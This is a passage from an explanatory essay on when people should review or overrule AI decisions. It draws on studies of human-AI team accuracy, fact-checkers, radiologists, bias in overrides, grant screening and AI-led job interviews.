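*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. However, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer, almost entirely different studies, all using generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. AI agents also selected the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

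The newer analysis links explanations to larger improvements over people working alone. This does not contradict the MIT Solve results, because the analysis compares different experiments, and the systems that gave explanations may also have been better or had easier tasks. MIT Solve's screeners, by contrast, saw the same recommendations with and without rationales.

People can make mistakes by overruling an AI system when it is right or following it when it is wrong. Researchers interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy found that when an AI system gave a high confidence score, fact-checkers who could see the score did worse than the system would have done alone. They sometimes overruled it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Radiologists made the opposite mistake in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. When a supposed AI system gave wrong suggestions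 about mammograms, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20 and 45%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

Human reviewers also do not reliably make decisions fairer. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga, Schoeffer and Kühl in which people read biographies and could overrule an AI's guess about whether each person was a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, but the explanations made their decisions neither more accurate nor fairer. In the European Commission's experiment, a fair AI system removed the staff's preference for women.

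The case for lighter human review is strongest when a decision has an agreed right answer, the AI has been more accurate than the organisation's own reviewers in a test, and the reviewers have no information that the AI lacks. Checking whether 5,000 applicants hold a required certificate may meet all three conditions. People could then review only the cases where the AI's confidence score is low, provided a test has shown that these scores are reliable. If mistakes are easy to correct, auditing a sample of the remaining cases may be enough.

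Higher average accuracy is not enough when some mistakes cost much more than others, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier cost example, suppose the extra review raised wrong overrides by 5 points instead of 2. Accuracy would fall by about 1.3 points, because the additional wrong overrides would outnumber the additional mistakes caught. But the foundation would still be $18.75 better off per case, since catching a mistake saves four times what a wrong override costs.

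The case that software judges more accurately than people is weaker for subjective criteria such as potential, because testing it requires a reference verdict, and the result depends on who supplies that verdict. If a foundation uses its past decisions as the standard, software that reproduces the foundation's old preferences will score well. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison with "the better of the two" has the same problem, because an organisation without an agreed right answer can't tell which of the two is better.

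Consistency can also work against unusual applicants. Suppose the well-sensor team applies to three foundations, and an officer at each has a 30% chance of liking the idea. If the officers decide independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one will advance it (1 − 0.7³). If all three foundations use the same model and it dislikes the idea, the chance is zero. Human disagreement is unfair to the applicant, but it gives an unfamiliar project more than one chance. Language models aren't perfectly consistent either. ChatGPT gave opposite answers about the runaway tram.

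Audits for equal treatment are useful even when the criteria are subjective. An employer can know that changing a candidate's name shouldn't change the verdict without knowing which candidates have the most potential. It can test whether a name change affects the verdict far more cheaply with software than with its staff. But the test can't determine whether a career break or informal English should count against someone, because that depends on what the employer values.

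An organisation may gain more by dividing work between people and AI than by having people review all of the AI's output. In an exploratory comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Jabarian and Henkel studied one such division, in which AI conducted job interviews and recruiters decided whom to hire. The study's 2025 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports that AI-led interviews increased job offers, the number of people who started work (by 18%) and the number still employed after 30 days (by 17%). Those figures are some evidence that the additional hires were suitable, but they can't show whether the recruiters rejected anyone who would have done better.
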